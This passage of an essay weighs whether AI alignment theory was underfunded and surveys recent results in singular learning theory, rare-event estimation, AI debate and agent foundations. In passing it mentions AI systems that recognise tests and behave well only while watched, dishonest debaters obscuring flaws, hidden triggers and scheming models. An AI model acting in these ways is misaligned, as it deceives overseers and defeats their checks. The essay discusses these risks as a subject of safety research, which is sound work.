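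Muehlhauser pointed out that critics rarely know why a funder refused a particular project. Some critics also share sources. The critic who called for more theory said such views were common in the most competent circles they knew, but people in one circle may have persuaded one another.

Staff have interests too. Mendel and his colleague were recruiting when they stressed how much another grantmaker could achieve. Berger was explaining a decision by the donor who supplied most of his organisation's money, and could hardly have criticised it in public.

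Other people may have kept quiet. Habryka guessed that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could reduce an applicant's chance of a grant. If theorists believed this, the public complaints would come mainly from people who no longer hoped for money. Muehlhauser had already pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it fundamentally. Both men could be right, because disagreeing about AI risk is safer than criticising the donor.

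Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Zabel gained nothing obvious by admitting that she had avoided projects that were hard to evaluate, and Open Philanthropy's staff made themselves look less competent by admitting that they might not recognise good work on agency. The critic who had the three calls moved towards the funder's side. Together these statements support the claim about missing knowledge fairly well and the claim about measurability somewhat less. The claim about the donor has good support for other fields but very little for theory.

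### Telling a blind spot from a disagreement

Open Philanthropy's staff knew about the theorists, because their 2025 call for proposals drew on ARC's research and on singular learning theory. But citing this work doesn't show that they could judge proposals to extend it.

One test for a blind spot is whether grantmakers can state the case for a theory in a way its supporters accept, then say which step they reject. Dewey passed this test in 2017, when Soares found his summary of MIRI's case decent, so their dispute was a disagreement rather than a sign of a blind spot. But Dewey left in 2021, and his understanding of agent foundations isn't evidence that his successors understood newer theories. Theorists should take the same test with the case for experiments, since the critic thought many of them would fail it.

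Another test would compare how staff and independent experts rank the same theory proposals, with the applicants' names removed. If staff understand theory but doubt its value, they should rank the proposals much as the experts do but fund fewer of them. Their ranking would have little to do with the experts' if they can't judge theory.

The test needs many proposals. If staff chose two out of ten at random, they would have a 38 per cent chance of picking at least one of the experts' top two. A single brilliant project that Open Philanthropy rejected or spotted is therefore weak evidence about whether it has a blind spot.

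Regranting would be a more practical test. Coefficient Giving could give each of the critic's ten candidates $200,000. The total, $2 million, is less than 2 per cent of what it spent on technical safety in 2025. Before each grant, its staff would record whether they would have chosen it themselves. Some years later, reviewers with no stake in the result would assess the projects without seeing the staff's answers. If the projects staff would have rejected did as well as those they would have chosen, the staff's judgement added little.

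The reviewers should include people who doubt theory, because a panel of theorists might share the regrantors' taste. Mathematicians could tell whether a theorem was new and difficult, but checking whether it describes real neural networks would require comparing its predictions with what trained models do.

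## Whether theory has proved relevant to deep learning

Theorists have compared some of their predictions with trained models, and the results help to show whether the sceptics were right, but not why Open Philanthropy held back. Most of the results date from 2025 and 2026, so nobody could have used them to turn down a theory grant in 2022. Knowing whether a funder's conclusion was correct also doesn't tell us whether the funder reached it through careful study or out of habit.

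Dewey, who in 2017 gave agent foundations about a 10 per cent chance of being very helpful, suggested testing theory by whether it helps people predict, explain or fix the behaviour of existing AI systems. How much it helps also matters, so a theory that predicts something engineers can easily measure passes only weakly.

### Singular learning theory

A trained network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The local learning coefficient describes how many settings close to the trained ones perform about as well. More exactly, it measures how quickly the volume of acceptable settings shrinks as the allowed extra error is reduced. If the coefficient is *λ* and the allowed extra error is already small, halving that error multiplies the volume by 2<sup>−*λ*</sup>. The table gives three examples for a model with two parameters.

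| Settings around the solution | *λ* | Volume left after halving the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| One best setting, and both parameters matter | 1 | 50% |
| One parameter makes no difference | 1/2 | 71% |
| Lines of best settings cross on very flat ground | 1/4 | 84% |

Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large language model. Researchers estimate it by randomly nudging the parameters around their trained values and recording how much worse the model gets on average. The estimate depends on how they set up the procedure, so they need an independent check that it measures anything real.

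In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested a prediction about compression. If many nearby settings work about as well, a network should still work when its parameters are rounded to a coarse grid. The theory implies that the number of bits needed for each parameter should rise in proportion to *λ*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training, including one with 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each copy more and more coarsely until its average prediction error had risen by a fixed amount. Over a large part of training, the precision a model needed rose linearly with its estimated *λ*, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

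That number is less impressive than it looks because the researchers left some of the saved copies out of the fits, and because both quantities rise as training goes on. Any two quantities that rise smoothly together will lie close to a line over a limited range. If one doubles and the other grows as its square, a straight line still fits with an R² of 0.99. The experiment is good evidence that the estimate tracks something real in networks of useful size, but weaker evidence for the exact relationship. The estimate also isn't needed to find out how far a model will compress, since that can be tested directly by compressing it.

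*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) comes closer to fixing something, because it attempts to change what a network learns. Wang and Murfet trained small networks to classify strings of brackets. A network could learn to check that the brackets nest properly, or only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they give different answers for a string such as "())(". When two solutions fit equally well, the theory's ideal learner favours the one with the smaller coefficient. With a million training examples, raising the unwanted solution's coefficient by 0.1 should multiply the odds against it by about four.

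Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affected each solution's coefficient, then changed the mix of examples to disfavor the unwanted solution. The proportion of networks that learned each rule shifted as they predicted. They also used the method in a language model with 3 million parameters to speed up or delay the formation of a circuit that continues repeated patterns.

These interventions changed trained networks in ways the theory suggested. But in the bracket task, the researchers knew both rules beforehand and could measure each, whereas a developer worried that a model might scheme has no scheming version to measure. The 3-million-parameter model is more than 2,000 times smaller than the largest one in the compression study. The method also assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as the ideal learner, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis rather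 than a theorem.

Singular learning theory therefore passes Dewey's test in small models, but in larger ones it passes only on a question of limited practical interest. In 2017, Dewey knew of no axiomatic theory of reasoning that had done as much.

### Estimating rare behaviour from a model's internals

Random sampling needs about a billion runs to find an event with a probability of one in a billion. Someone who understood how the model worked might need far fewer. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simplified example in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million samples in total, and multiplying the three estimates gives the probability of the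 catastrophe.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They picked words or fragments of words that a model produced between once in 100,000 and once in a billion random inputs. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of input to find the true frequencies, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs to estimate them.

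The best methods searched for inputs that triggered the rare word, then corrected for having searched. The method closest to ARC's theory instead split the network's internal activity on each of 65,536 runs into two components, assumed the components were independent, and recombined them into about 4.3 billion artificial cases. It beat ordinary sampling but did worse than the search methods.

Wu and Hilton still thought the second approach worth pursuing, because searching sometimes can't work. SHA-256, a standard function in cryptography, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. Yet it's easy to estimate how often that output occurs by treating the outputs as random. A hidden trigger in an AI system could be just as hard to find.

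Parulekar and Liu (2026), two researchers at Johns Hopkins, repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and complicated the ranking. They point out that the search methods often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest words. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for this with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates and added their own method, which reaches a rare event through a chain of likelier ones. For instance, nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance lead to a one-in-a-billion event.

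When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method did best on two of the three models and about tied on the third. When underestimates counted for more, the method based on ARC's theory did better because its estimates tend to be too high, an error that a safety auditor may well prefer. Coefficient Giving paid for part of this work. The models again had at most four layers, and nobody knows whether the results would hold for a modern model.

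Meanwhile, ARC turned to simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks with random parameters. Their method starts with the statistical distribution of the inputs and calculates, without running the network, how each layer changes the averages, the correlations between pairs of units, and more complicated relationships among larger groups.

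They proved that for a network of fixed depth and *n* units per layer, the method can match the accuracy of sampling in about 1/*n* of the time, once *n* is large enough. The proof covers the average random network and requires each unit's response to be a polynomial, a condition they expect can be relaxed. In experiments with 256 units per layer and the same computation for each method, the best versions were roughly 1,000 times as accurate as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as accurate when it had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

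The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent. Sampling with the same computation would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction. ARC expects the next step, handling networks as they train, to be much harder, and calls it "clearly essential" if the method is to be of practical use. So on Dewey's test ARC had less to show in 2026 than in 2024, when the networks were at least trained. ARC had a good reason for the change, since beating sampling gave it a concrete goal, and its researchers made faster progress in 2025 than they had in years. But that goal is an intermediate one, and progress towards it is only indirect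 evidence that theory can explain a trained model.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who has returned to run ARC, describes how far theory still has to go. He can give simple mathematics problems to GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, and count how many it solves, but neither he nor anyone else can predict that number by analysing how the model works.

### Debate between AI systems

Beth Barnes found the main obstacle to supervising AI through debate, which is that a dishonest debater can win with an argument too complicated for either side to find its flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to find it. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability. The prover then picks a claim and argues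 that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't reliably pick out a wrong probability. The idea resembles logical induction, where prices are good enough if no trader of limited ability can exploit them.

The theorem is that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, if the argument is stable. An argument is stable when small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims make little difference to the conclusion. Some arguments are not stable. If a conclusion requires 100 independent claims to be true, its probability is 37 per cent when each claim has a probability of 99 per cent, but 13 per cent when each has a probability of 98 per cent. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but an honest prover may fail to establish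 a true one, which makes the method less useful but no less safe.

This is progress on a problem that people had seen in practice, though Irving himself has said that nobody has a good solution yet. Whether it helps with real systems also depends on training, because the theorem is about what a good debater could do, and a network may never learn to do it. Resolution likewise says that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe outcomes.

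Debate theory hasn't passed Dewey's test, but current models debate too poorly to test the theorem well. If a debate between two of them fails, the cause could be bad rules or just weak debaters.

### Agent foundations

Two lines of research in agent foundations have produced theorems that a sceptic should take seriously as mathematics.

Vanessa Kosoy and a colleague introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian learner does well if one of the hypotheses it started with is true. But the real world is too complicated for any agent to describe completely and correctly, especially since the world includes the agent. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore works with sets of probabilities and chooses the option with the best worst case. Suppose one slot machine pays out between 40 and 90 per cent of the time and another between 50 and 60 per cent, and the agent can't narrow these ranges.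 It plays the second machine, because the worst case there is 50 per cent rather than 40.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studied an agent that has to learn the ranges by playing. She proved a limit on how much more it loses than an agent that knew the ranges from the start, and that in some cases no method could avoid losses of a certain size. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach to a wider class of decisions.

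*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) moves from proofs to agents that learn by trial and error, and compares them with classical ones. This is closer to what Dewey wanted than a proof alone, but an agent built for the worst case ought to do better in it. Dewey wanted to know whether the theory helps anyone understand or repair the systems people already use, and those weren't built on infra-Bayesian principles.

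The other line of work concerns natural abstractions, the idea that different minds studying the same world will tend to arrive at the same concepts. If that's true, people might be able to find human concepts inside an AI system and refer to them when they specify its goals. John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a version of the idea in *Natural Latents* (2025). If a bent coin is flipped 1,000 times, either half of the flips gives a good estimate of how bent it is, and once someone knows how bent it is, one half doesn't help them predict the other. Wentworth and Lorell showed that when two agents make the same predictions and each has a concept with these two properties, either agent's concept can be translated into the other's.

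The theorem is about ideal agents that already agree in their predictions. To apply it to neural networks, someone would have to find the concepts it describes in one trained network and show that they match those in another. Finding similar concepts in two language models wouldn't be enough, because the models may have learned from much the same text.

These results don't contradict Dewey, who doubted whether the field's theorems would apply to the AI systems people were going to build, not whether the field could produce theorems.

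### Is it fair to test theory on today's systems?

Resolution's founders conceded that no theory non-profit had yet affected deep learning at frontier scale. Several of them came from Timaeus, so the concession covered their own work and carries more weight than it would from a critic.

Alignment theorists could reply that they never meant their work mainly for present systems, which developers can test and fix. The theory is for systems so capable that one failure might be irreversible, or that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Christiano makes a similar case. He puts the chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent, and wants a backup ready because there may be only months or years to develop one.

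The reply works well for debate, where the theorem matters most when the debaters are far more capable than their judge, but less well for theories of how networks learn. Christiano expects AI to change less between now and superhuman systems than it did over the past ten years. If he's right, a theory that will explain those systems should already explain something about GPT-5.6. Someone who expects a very different kind of AI can reject the test more consistently, but then has to say why the theory will fit that AI when nobody knows what it will look like.

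Christiano gives ARC only about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. Dewey's figure for agent foundations was also 10 per cent, and neither man thought such odds ruled out funding. A sceptical funder could accept Christiano's estimate but disagree with him about what else the money could do.

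### Would more money have produced more?

Some theorists would say that the field has produced few results because it had little funding, and this has some merit. Open Philanthropy gave theory very little directly in 2023 and 2024, and Timaeus dropped some planned projects partly for lack of money. Experiments on larger models also need expensive equipment. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which applies singular learning theory to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, used as many as 40 high-end processors at once. Resolution also says that work at frontier scale takes more engineering than a small non-profit can easily manage, although its founders were arguing for a large one.

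Recent results have also tended to follow new funding. UK AISI funded the compression study, and its Alignment Project helped pay for ARC's work on random networks. The research might have happened without these grants, but funders who wanted results in deep learning theory did get some.

A small budget also makes failure less informative. As an invented example, say each $1 million has a 5 per cent chance of producing something that changes how companies train their models if theory is promising, and a 0.5 per cent chance if it isn't. After $5 million, the probability of no such result is 77 per cent if theory is promising and 98 per cent if it isn't, so failure is only about 1.3 times as likely in the second case. After $100 million, the probabilities are 0.6 per cent and 61 per cent, and the ratio is about 100. Although $100 million spent quickly wouldn't buy 20 times as much progress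 as $5 million, the example shows why theory's record so far is weak evidence against it, and why a failure by Resolution, with its $160 million, would be much stronger evidence.

Poor funding could explain alignment theory's lack of results, but it gives no reason to expect results from more money, because a hopeless field with no money would lack them too. A funder has to judge the field's promise by the quality of the work already done. On that basis, the case for singular learning theory and for estimating rare events is better than it was in 2022.

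Underfunding is a weaker excuse for agent foundations than for theory of deep learning. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $14.6 million, several times what it gave to theory of deep learning over the next five years, though perhaps only part of MIRI's money went to agent foundations. A defender could say that $14.6 million is tiny compared with what AI companies spend on experiments, or that agent foundations needs decades. If powerful AI is close, a defender who says it needs decades concedes much of the sceptic's case.

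### Why one kind of theory can't vouch for the other

If Wang and Murfet's method worked on the largest models, it would show that mathematics has something to offer deep learning. It wouldn't answer Dewey's doubts, which were about axioms for ideal reasoning. Singular learning theory could be right about which solutions training favours while infra-Bayesianism and natural abstractions remained irrelevant to any system that people build.

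Success might even strengthen the case against agent foundations, because a funder with a fixed budget for theory would then have a proven alternative. Dewey had already rated agent foundations lower because he thought other research was more promising.

ARC wants to estimate what a neural network will do without running it, which is much the same problem as MIRI's logical uncertainty, applied to networks. If ARC succeeds with trained networks, MIRI will have been right that the question mattered. But ARC's method tracks averages and correlations from one layer to the next and doesn't use MIRI's betting market, so its success would be little evidence for or against MIRI's answer.
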